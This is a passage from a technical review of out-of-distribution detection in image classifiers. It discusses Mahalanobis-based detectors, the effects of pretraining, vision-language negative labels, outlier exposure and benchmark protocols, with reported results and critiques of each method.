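None of these changes helps if a fox has the features (6, 0), exactly those of an average dog. Li and colleagues call such features indistinguishable. They trained a small network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7% at detecting dogs. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

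*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines how unfamiliar images come to resemble a known class. It decomposes the features of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, into many components that are each active for few images. Photographs from iNaturalist that the network labeled "plant pot" activated the components typical of plant pots and hardly any of those typical of rose hips. However, they activated the plant pot components more weakly than photographs of real plant pots did, and a detector can use this difference.

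A detector can also fail when the features separate OOD from ID inputs, because the distance adds up deviations in all directions. Suppose one known class has 512 independent Gaussian features, and OOD inputs differ from it by five standard deviations in a single feature. That feature alone gives an AUROC of nearly 100%. But the squared distance of an ID input averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 25 to that average, so the AUROC of the distance over all 512 features is about 70%. Li and colleagues call this the problem of irrelevant features.

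The experiments used two oracles, which are detectors that use information a developer would not have, to separate the two problems. The ID images came from ImageNet, and the OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist, and photographs of textures. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers.

- The first oracle is a linear classifier trained on labeled ID and OOD features and tested on held-out ones. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining error to indistinguishable features.
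- The second oracle is the Mahalanobis detector restricted to selected principal components, the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary most. Li and colleagues kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and attribute the gain to the removal of irrelevant features.

The second oracle raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis detector and the linear classifier. But the best components depend on the OOD data. In one transformer, using the 32 best components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse on textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are also meant to discount irrelevant directions, but they can use only ID data to find them. On the vision transformers, they performed negligibly better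 than the ordinary Mahalanobis detector or no better at all.

Choosing components using the OOD data is therefore useful for diagnosis but not as a detection method. It shows that the features contained much of the information needed to detect those inputs.

### How far "irreducible" error holds

Li and colleagues call the first oracle's error irreducible and say that no feature-based method can avoid it. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because a linear classifier divides the feature space with one flat boundary and other rules can do better. If ID features lie near 0 and OOD features lie near −3 and 3 in equal numbers, every linear score has an AUROC of about 50%, while the distance from 0 separates them almost perfectly. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may well form clusters that a flat boundary separates poorly from OOD features between them.

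The Mahalanobis score is not linear, so the oracle does not strictly bound the performance of even the detector it is meant to explain. The actual limit comes from the ratio of the ID and OOD densities in feature space, which is unknown. The oracle also uses only the last layer before the logits, and earlier layers may preserve differences that this layer has lost.

The dog results call for the same caution. Dogs and cats overlap almost entirely in a plot of the first two principal components, but other components may still separate them, and the 53.7% figure comes from one detector. The basic argument still holds because no rule can separate inputs whose features are identical, but how often inputs have identical features is unknown. Measured error falls slowly as networks get larger.

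### Why narrow training may discard the evidence

A network trained only on microscope slides of tissue has no obvious reason to represent the fact that its input is a slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. By "domain" they mean a kind of data, such as slides or satellite images, and not a pair of distributions as in learning theory. They split an input $x$ into features $x_d$ that reveal its kind and features $x_y$ that determine its class, and assume that the two are independent. They then suppose that training chooses a representation $z$ that minimizes

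$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\,I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $y$ is the class, and $\beta$ sets how much predicting the class is worth relative to keeping the representation simple. Because of the independence, $I(x;z)$ is at least $I(x_d;z) + I(x_y;z)$. Information about $x_d$ therefore raises the first term, but it does not help predict the class, so it cannot improve the second. At the minimum, $I(x_d;z)=0$, which means that the representation has discarded everything that reveals the kind of data.

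Ordinary training does not minimize this objective. The usual classification loss contains no penalty on $I(x;z)$, so it neither rewards nor directly penalizes keeping $x_d$. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Independence is also doubtful, because the stain that marks a picture as a tissue slide may also help distinguish one tissue from another.

The theorem also doesn't establish how a network responds to foreign inputs, because mutual information is an average over a distribution, and training only involves the training distribution. If every training picture is gray, color carries zero information about $z$ in any network, even one that would react strongly to a red picture.

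Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on narrow datasets and tested it on held-out classes of the same kind and on unrelated images, such as handwritten digits. The experiments show partial loss. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Detector | FPR@95, new classes of the same kind | FPR@95, other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 64.4% | 25.8% |
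| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbors, pretrained features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Pretrained filter, then nearest neighbors | 64.3% | 2.5% |

Accepting 38.9% of images that are as foreign as digits and street scenes is a serious failure. But the Mahalanobis detector rejected more than four in five of these images using features from the same network. That would be hard to explain if the features contained no information about the kind of image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this information directly. Poor detection sets only a low lower bound on it, so the features could contain any larger amount. The paper's abstract also gives an FPR@95 of 53% on digits for a network trained on medical images, but in the results for colon tissue, 53% is the average over eight OOD datasets and the figure for digits alone is 38.2%.

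The last row of the table describes their remedy. A separate pretrained network, left unchanged, first rejects foreign kinds of images, and the fine-tuned network then looks for new classes. This works well on most datasets, but outliers in the training data can weaken it. Yang and colleagues set the filter's threshold to accept 99% of training images. In a collection of rocks, outliers such as a photograph of a marble countertop pushed the threshold so high that the combined detector accepted 52.5% of foreign images. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images lowered that figure to 27.9%.

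*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives a geometric version of the account that allows for partial loss. It starts from neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier's features to contract toward their class averages. Directions that do not separate the known classes then shrink, including those that would reveal a foreign input. The paper predicts severe loss on narrow datasets but not on varied ones such as ImageNet. However, stronger collapse improved detection, though it hurt generalization, in work by Harun and colleagues cited in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025).

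### Architecture, training recipe and layer

The same detector can do well on one network and badly on another with the same design. Müller and Hein tested four versions of one vision transformer, pretrained on the same large image collection with different recipes. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR@95 ranged from 25.7% to 54.2% and was worst on the version with the highest classification accuracy. Normalization narrowed the range to between 27.5% and 38.2%. Krumpl and colleagues, whose work Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarize, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found none that was best for every recipe.

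Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the architecture and the severity of the shift. On convolutional networks, scores based on margins between classes did best on near-OOD inputs, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how much of a feature vector falls outside the usual ID directions.

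They also tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from how far a network's features had collapsed. A predictor fitted on one convolutional architecture and applied to another, without OOD data for the new network, reduced the performance gap to the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. But each shortlist was scored by its best member, which a developer could identify only with OOD data, and a list with several entries has an advantage over a single fixed choice. The predictor was also fitted to benchmark results from other networks, so relying on it means assuming that deployment will resemble those benchmarks.

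The choice of layer raises the same difficulty. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed confidence scores from the features at each layer of seven kinds of network. The final layer usually worked best on its own. Averaging the scores of several layers helped consistently only for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the best combination differed between ID datasets. They proposed choosing the layers whose combined scores on ID images are most concentrated. On one version of CLIP, this lowered the FPR@95 from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on a collection of scenes.

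Results conflict on whether the Mahalanobis distance should emphasize directions in which ID features barely vary. In Li and colleagues' Gaussian experiment with a ResNet-50, a worse fit improved detection. The change amounted to moving from the Mahalanobis distance toward ordinary distance, which removes that emphasis. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) found the opposite on medical images, using a small network trained to reconstruct ID features and applying the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. Unfamiliar images stood out most in the directions where errors on ID images were small and stable. Normalization, which helped Müller and Hein, made this detector worse because it reduced the differences between directions.

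Di Salvo and colleagues report an average AUROC of 86.0% for their detector, compared with 85.3% for Mahalanobis++ and 55.8% for the maximum softmax probability, so using distance instead of confidence mattered far more than which distance was used. Their detector's results varied widely between tasks. Its AUROC was 94.0% when the ID data were chest X-rays of adults and the OOD data were X-rays of children. It was 59.2% on photographs of skin lesions, where the OOD images showed a type of lesion missing from a training set of 1,535 images, and no other detector did better.

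## What large-scale pretraining adds

A network can learn features that preserve more differences if it is first trained on a much larger and more varied dataset (pretraining) and then on the ID data (fine-tuning). In 2021 this approach greatly improved results on a near-OOD task where earlier methods had made little progress.

### From 85% to 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

The ID data are CIFAR-100 and the OOD data are CIFAR-10. These two sets of small photographs share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and trucks in CIFAR-10. The best AUROC was about 85%, whereas several methods came close to 99% when the OOD images were house numbers.

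In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100, then scored test images by Mahalanobis distance or maximum softmax probability. The best single network, a vision transformer with a convolutional front end, had an AUROC of 96.23%. In *OODformer*, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) reported 96.1% with a similar design.

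| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ViT-B/16 with convolutional front end | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
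| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

Classification accuracy does not explain the gain. BiT R101x3, a large convolutional network, classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 did, but its AUROC was 5.4 percentage points lower. Pretraining on a large dataset is not enough on its own, because the smaller BiT network had the same pretraining data and still fell short of the old record. Fort and colleagues suggest that the difference in architecture may be responsible. If so, attention is not essential, since MLP-Mixer does not use it and did almost as well.

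The networks in the last two rows have nearly the same accuracy, but one was pretrained with labels and the other without. The one pretrained with labels had an AUROC 4.3 points higher, though both beat the old record.

The researchers also tried the task themselves, picking out the images that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class from a random selection. They estimated human performance at an AUROC of 96%. This is a rough figure based on a few people, and the researchers do not claim it is the best a human could do. Their task was also easier than the network's, because they knew the ten OOD classes and only had to remember those.

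### Why broad pretraining could help

Fort and colleagues attribute the gain to a reduction in shortcut learning, the tendency of a network to rely on any cue that is good enough for its training task. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks can rely on fur, but one pretrained on thousands of classes has also had to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, and it may keep many of these features after fine-tuning.

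They illustrate this by plotting the features of two ID classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one OOD class, cars. In a small network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlapped and the cars had low Mahalanobis distances. A pretrained vision transformer separated the groups before any fine-tuning, but its distances distinguished the cars only after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Although the plot shows only three classes in two dimensions, it fits the distinction between indistinguishable and irrelevant features: pretraining provides features that separate the groups, and fine-tuning makes the distance depend more on the features that matter for the ID classes.

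Their experiments with sample outliers give firmer evidence. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, with 100 outputs for the ID classes and 10 for the OOD classes. They scored each image by the total probability of the ID classes. The table gives AUROCs for different numbers of sample images from each CIFAR-10 class.

| Sample images per OOD class | Pretrained only | Also fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
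|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% |
| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% |

So even without fine-tuning, the features contained most of the information needed to separate the two datasets. With fine-tuning, a total of ten images was enough to reach 98.70%. But those images came from the same ten classes as the OOD test images. The experiment therefore shows that a developer needs few examples to cover a kind of input that has already turned up, but not whether the same ten images would help detect an eleventh class.

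The approach also helped beyond images, on a genomics benchmark that uses ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as ID data and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD test data. Each input is a sequence of 250 DNA letters. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to predict a hidden 15% of the letters, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten ID classes.

| | Earlier convolutional network | Pretrained transformer |
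|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 85.93% | 89.84% |
| AUROC, maximum softmax probability | 65.84% | 73.53% |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis | 64.75% | 77.49% |

The comparison changes both the architecture and the pretraining, so it cannot separate their effects. An AUROC of 77% is also modest for a field in which 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes. Adding a small number of sequences from the OOD test classes to the training data raised the AUROC to 88.48%.

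### Pretraining by filling in missing patches

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that pretraining on classification still encourages shortcuts, because the network needs to learn only patterns that distinguish the classes. They instead use masked image modeling, which divides an image into patches, hides some, and trains a vision transformer to predict a code for each hidden patch from the visible ones. To do this well, the network has to represent much more about the image than its class.

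The full method, MOOD, then trains the network on ImageNet-21k with labels, fine-tunes it on the ID data and scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 93.5% for the same kind of network pretrained on classification. MOOD used one vision transformer and no sample outliers.

However, the paper's ablation does not support its subtitle, "Masked Image Modeling is All You Need". All four versions below begin with masked image modeling.

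| Further training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2% |
| ImageNet-21k labels | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100 labels | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-21k labels, then CIFAR-100 labels | 98.3% |

Without the ImageNet-21k labels, the method scored slightly below the 85% that researchers had reached before the 2021 results. Reconstruction seems to give classification training a better starting point, but most of the gain over the old record depends on labels for thousands of classes. Those classes include cats, dogs, ships and trucks, which also appear in the OOD test set.

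### Whether the unseen classes were really unseen

This raises an objection to all the image results so far. CIFAR-10 is OOD relative to the network's last stage of training, but the network probably learned the CIFAR-10 classes during pretraining. A high AUROC may then show that the network can distinguish a familiar object, such as a truck, from the 100 classes in its last stage of training. It would be weaker evidence of how the network handles an object it has never encountered in any form.

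Li and colleagues found evidence that such overlap matters. They tested 54 image models with ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data. Among the most accurate models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC than others with about the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so these models had been pretrained on the classes that the test treated as OOD.

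Overlap between the pretraining data and the OOD data does not always help, though. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested networks pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. One of the OOD sets, ImageNet-30, consisted of new images from 30 of the pretraining classes. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability.

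| Network and pretraining | CIFAR-10 as OOD | ImageNet-30 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| Small vision transformer, with labels | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| Small vision transformer, without labels (DINO) | 73.3% | 56.6% |

Networks pretrained with labels detected the familiar classes better than they detected CIFAR-10, while those pretrained without labels did much worse on the familiar classes, in one case no better than guessing. Accuracy again does not explain the gap, since the DINO network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the vision transformer pretrained with labels. Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the features cluster. Training with labels pulls images of a class together, so a familiar OOD class forms a compact group that can lie outside the regions of the ID classes. Training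 without labels spreads the OOD class's images out, and some fall inside those regions. They propose measuring nearest-neighbor distances in the pretrained features, without using the new classifier's boundaries.

They also point out that the OOD images in the 2021 experiments were small and blurry, unlike the pretraining images, and they classify CIFAR-10 as data that the pretrained network has no information about. This only partly answers the objection, because a network that has been trained to recognize trucks in sharp photographs can often recognize a blurry one, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 also trains it on blurry images.

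The most direct control is to remove the supposedly unseen classes from the pretraining data and repeat the test. *OpenPatch* (2023), which detects unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, removed every pretraining class that matched or was related to a test class. Performance fell slightly, which the paper attributes mostly to the smaller amount of data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) retrained a ResNet-50 without the relevant ImageNet classes. To make desk chairs unseen, for example, it left out desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. The effect was marginal, but the task was to group and classify new objects, which is related to OOD detection but not identical to it.

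Both controls suggest that broad features carry over to classes missing from pretraining. Neither repeats the experiment that gave 96% with the CIFAR-10 classes removed from ImageNet-21k, so it is unknown how much of that gain depends on overlap. The genomics result is the closest thing to a control in the 2021 paper. Its pretraining data included unlabeled sequences from 60 other OOD classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, but none from the OOD test classes. The AUROC improved by about 13 points but stayed below 80%.

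How much this matters depends on the inputs a deployed system will receive. A fox is new to a cat-and-dog classifier but not to a network pretrained on a broad collection of animals, and the developer can take advantage of that overlap. A lesion from a newly discovered disease would be new to both. Benchmarks built from common objects mostly test inputs like the fox, which the pretraining data already covers.

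### How far scale goes

Errors shrink as pretraining data and networks grow, as expected if both preserve more differences, but the improvement is slow. In the test of 54 models, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy for weak and middling models. Above about 75% accuracy, the results scattered and the pretraining data mattered more.

In a separate comparison of 12 models, Li and colleagues used their first oracle, the linear classifier, to estimate how much of the error came from indistinguishable features. The largest model was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. Even with its features, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%, an error of more than 5%. The best practical detector always did worse than this classifier. At the FPR@95 threshold, the maximum logit still accepted 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD images with the DINOv2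 model, compared with 80.4% with a ResNet-50.

A newer benchmark is even harder. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for OOD images in ImageNet's validation set, which nearly all such studies use as ID data. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabeled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain.

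Two trained annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 images. They could consult a description generated by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the classes a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes often confused with the original label. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the three either reached a consensus or marked the image as ambiguous.

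In total, 655 images were OOD, 962 showed a known class, and 980 were ambiguous. An image counted as OOD only if the annotators could name what it showed and found no ImageNet class anywhere in it. One such image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray. The 655 OOD images cover 522 concepts, and 358 of the images show a close relative of the labeled class, such as a different breed or a similar species.

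The evaluation combined 21 detectors with eight networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest FPR@95 that any detector achieved with each of four networks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | 6.7 billion | 90.1% | 64.4% |

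A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's features without changing the network. DINOv3-7B is about 260 times the size of ResNet50, but its FPR@95 was only 15.8 points lower. These figures are favorable because they use whichever detector did best on the OOD images. For DINOv3-7B, that was the normalized version of relative Mahalanobis, which beat the runner-up by 2.8 points.

With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR@95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO, another benchmark that its makers had checked by hand. Even with a set of only 655 images, the uncertainty is less than 4 points in either direction, far too little to explain the gap.

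The images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are difficult partly because people had already accepted each one as an example of an ImageNet class, so many are easy to mistake. They also passed through the same collection process as the ID images, which removes the differences in style and quality that help detectors on other benchmarks. By the literal definition they are not OOD, since they come from the distribution that produced the ID data. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar labeling mistakes, in which case training has taught the networks to give some such images a known label. The benchmark therefore measures whether detectors can recognize an unknown class when nothing else has changed, and its results provide little evidence about how well they detect unfamiliar cameras or scenes.

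### Detection by comparing images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions to give matching pairs similar vectors. This allows zero-shot classification, in which the developer supplies only the names of the classes and no training images. If $h(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ and $t_c$ is the vector for the name of class $c$, both scaled to length 1, the probability of class $c$ is

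$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{h(x)^\top t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{h(x)^\top t_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01 in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* experiments. Maximum concept matching (MCM) uses the highest of these probabilities as its score. It is the maximum softmax probability with names in place of trained outputs, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the names are "cat" and "dog", and a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.22 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". The MCM score is $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$, because the fox looks more like a dog than like a cat.

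A developer can also give the model names of things that are not ID. With $\hat t_m$ for the vectors of these negative labels, the score becomes the share of the total similarity that goes to the ID names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{h(x)^\top t_c/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{h(x)^\top t_c/\tau} + \sum_m e^{h(x)^\top \hat t_m/\tau}}.$$

If the fox has a similarity of 0.30 to the word "fox" and 0.12 to "airplane", adding "fox" lowers its score to 0.007, while adding "airplane" instead leaves the score above 0.99999.

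Fort and colleagues introduced this kind of score in 2021. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP's AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.49%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names as negative labels raised it to 94.68%, although CLIP had not been fine-tuned on either dataset. Against images of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%. Fort later showed in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) that small deliberate changes to an image can undo the gains from pretraining, including CLIP's.

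In these tests, the developer knew exactly what the OOD images would show. NegLabel, a later method, doesn't need this knowledge. It takes thousands of negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, choosing those least similar to the ID names to avoid rejecting ID images by mistake. For a cat-and-dog classifier, this favors words like "airplane" over "fox", so NegLabel should work better for far OOD inputs than for near ones.

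Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists of negative labels on their 655 images, using eight vision-language models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. SigLIP2-g performed best.

| Negative labels | Average FPR@95 | FPR@95 with SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores, including MCM) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet words (NegLabel) | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
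| About 20 close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet words and close relatives together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct labels of the OOD images | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Without negative labels, the eight models ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%, all worse than the best supervised networks. Using close relatives of the ImageNet classes as negative labels made the largest practical difference. A language model generated about 19,600 of these labels by listing things similar to each class that are not ImageNet classes themselves. The paper's abstract says that no combination gets below 51%, a figure that comes from SigLIP2-g with generated negative labels, whereas the best supervised result is 64.4%. The abstract's figure excludes the last row, which uses the answers and so is not a deployable detector.

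That last row shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the known classes once the right word is on the list. Scale has therefore solved much of the problem of missing differences, at least for things that have names and appear in internet captions. The remaining problem is choosing the words. A list of negative labels is information about the OOD inputs, which the impossibility theorems assume the developer doesn't have, and its usefulness depends on how well it covers those inputs. Language models can now write much better lists than WordNet provides, but the best list still missed half of these images.

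## Training and tuning detectors on sample outliers

A developer can describe what might turn up with a list of negative labels, or supply examples of it by training the network on pictures of things other than cats and dogs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed the standard version of this second approach. The training outliers do not have to match the OOD inputs that will arrive in deployment. The hope is that a network trained to be unconfident on enough varied outliers will also be unconfident on other unfamiliar inputs.

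### The outlier exposure loss

The developer takes a trained classifier and continues training it on ID examples and outliers together, minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the distribution of the sample outliers. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is lowest when every class gets a probability of $1/K$. If the cat-and-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog" with 99% probability, the second term is 2.31 for that picture, compared with 0.69 if it gives each animal 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images. After training, the maximum softmax probability serves as the score, as before.

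The table shows AUROCs before and after outlier exposure, averaged over several OOD test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for the two CIFAR networks from a huge collection of small web images, after removing the CIFAR pictures from it. The outliers for the movie reviews were sentences from Wikipedia.

| ID data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
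| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Photographs of scenes (Places365) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Movie reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Outlier exposure also helped density models, using a loss that pushes the likelihood of outliers below that of ID images. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% for detecting house numbers and from 52.4% to 68.5% for detecting CIFAR-100 images.

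Sample outliers give a detector some of the information that the impossibility theorems assume it lacks, but only about one OOD distribution. How much outlier exposure helps with inputs from other distributions therefore depends on which outliers are used.

### Which outliers help

Synthetic outliers would save developers from collecting real ones, but they helped little in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. When the team used noisy copies of images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected other OOD inputs no better than before. The team also tested a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce images. An earlier method had trained it to generate examples near the classifier's decision boundary. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the GAN raised the AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

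The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with thirty classes, and 85.3% with fifty. Using many more than 50,000 images from the web collection worked only slightly better than using 50,000.

The outliers helped even when they did not resemble the OOD test inputs. A house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training with ordinary photographs as outliers. It was more important that the outliers resemble the ID data. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the outliers to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could reduce the loss by learning a superficial difference between the two datasets, such as formatting. Emphasizing the hardest outliers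 improved detection of the hardest test inputs but slightly weakened detection of noise.

### What the training costs

Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects generalization by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using an outlier set called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD datasets, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. But it lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shifts, which still showed the ten known classes, and also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

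This is probably because the loss trains the classifier to be uncertain about a large and varied set of pictures, and a blurred cat may resemble some of those pictures more than it resembles a sharp cat. For a developer who wants the classifier to label blurred cats correctly, the training then improves detection of foxes but worsens performance on cats.

The size of this loss of accuracy probably depends on the training procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible, and for most image networks they added outliers only during ten final passes through the data. Li and colleagues used the same weight of 0.5 but trained with outliers for 100 passes. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the number of passes, so a developer would have to measure accuracy on shifted ID images for each new model.

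### An extra class for everything else

A classifier trained with outlier exposure can still choose only among the known classes. An alternative is to add an "other" class alongside classes such as "cat" and "dog", and to use the sample outliers as its training examples. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch between classification and detection, but found that it works only for inputs similar to the training outliers.

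In their experiment on CIFAR-100, the two known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "other" class consisted of cups and skyscrapers. They tested the network on the remaining 96 classes and used a language model to measure how similar each class's name was to the names of the training classes. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", since they are similar to cups, but it was inaccurate on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

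The experiment used only two classes of outliers, and the results of Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that thirty would have covered much more. It is therefore weak evidence of how well a large, varied "other" class would work, but it does show that such a class does not necessarily become a general category for novelty. A network can separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers by learning to recognize animals, which would not separate porcupines from hamsters. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, even with many outliers, adding an extra class was less competitive than training the network to have low confidence in every known class when it sees an outlier.

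### Testing on a dataset the fit never used

Many detectors leave the network unchanged and use OOD images only to fit the parameters of the score. ODIN fits two constants this way, and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector fits its layer weights. Researchers usually fit on some images from an OOD dataset and test on other images from the same dataset. This rules out memorizing individual images, but a score that only recognizes that dataset can do as well on the test as one that detects novelty.

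Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured the difference on 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. They split the ID validation images and each OOD dataset into halves, one for fitting and one for testing, and compared two protocols:

- **Usual protocol:** to test on photographs of textures, for example, fit the score on ID images and the other half of the textures.
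- **Hold-out protocol:** fit the score on ID images and halves of all the other OOD datasets, then test it on the same textures as before.

Both protocols use the same test images and the same ID images for fitting, so any gap between their results comes from the choice of OOD datasets for fitting. Lee and Kang call the average gap "inflation".

For comparison they needed a strong score with nothing to tune. If $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class $c$, computed on features scaled to length 1 as in Mahalanobis++, their score is

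$$s(x) = \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \log \min_c d_c(x).$$

The VarRatio score is high when an input lies close to one class and its distances to the various classes differ widely. It had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. The table shows what fitting on OOD data added.

| Score | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
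| VarRatio, no OOD data | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary measures | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Small network on the same 13 measures | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Small network on all features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

Under the usual protocol, a linear fit on the features improves on VarRatio by 9.78 percentage points on ImageNet. The gain falls to 2.52 points when the fit is tested on a new OOD dataset, but this smaller gain is real and appears on all 11 networks. On CIFAR-100, the same fit seems to add almost 14 points under the usual protocol, but on new OOD data it falls 6.14 points below the score that used no OOD data.

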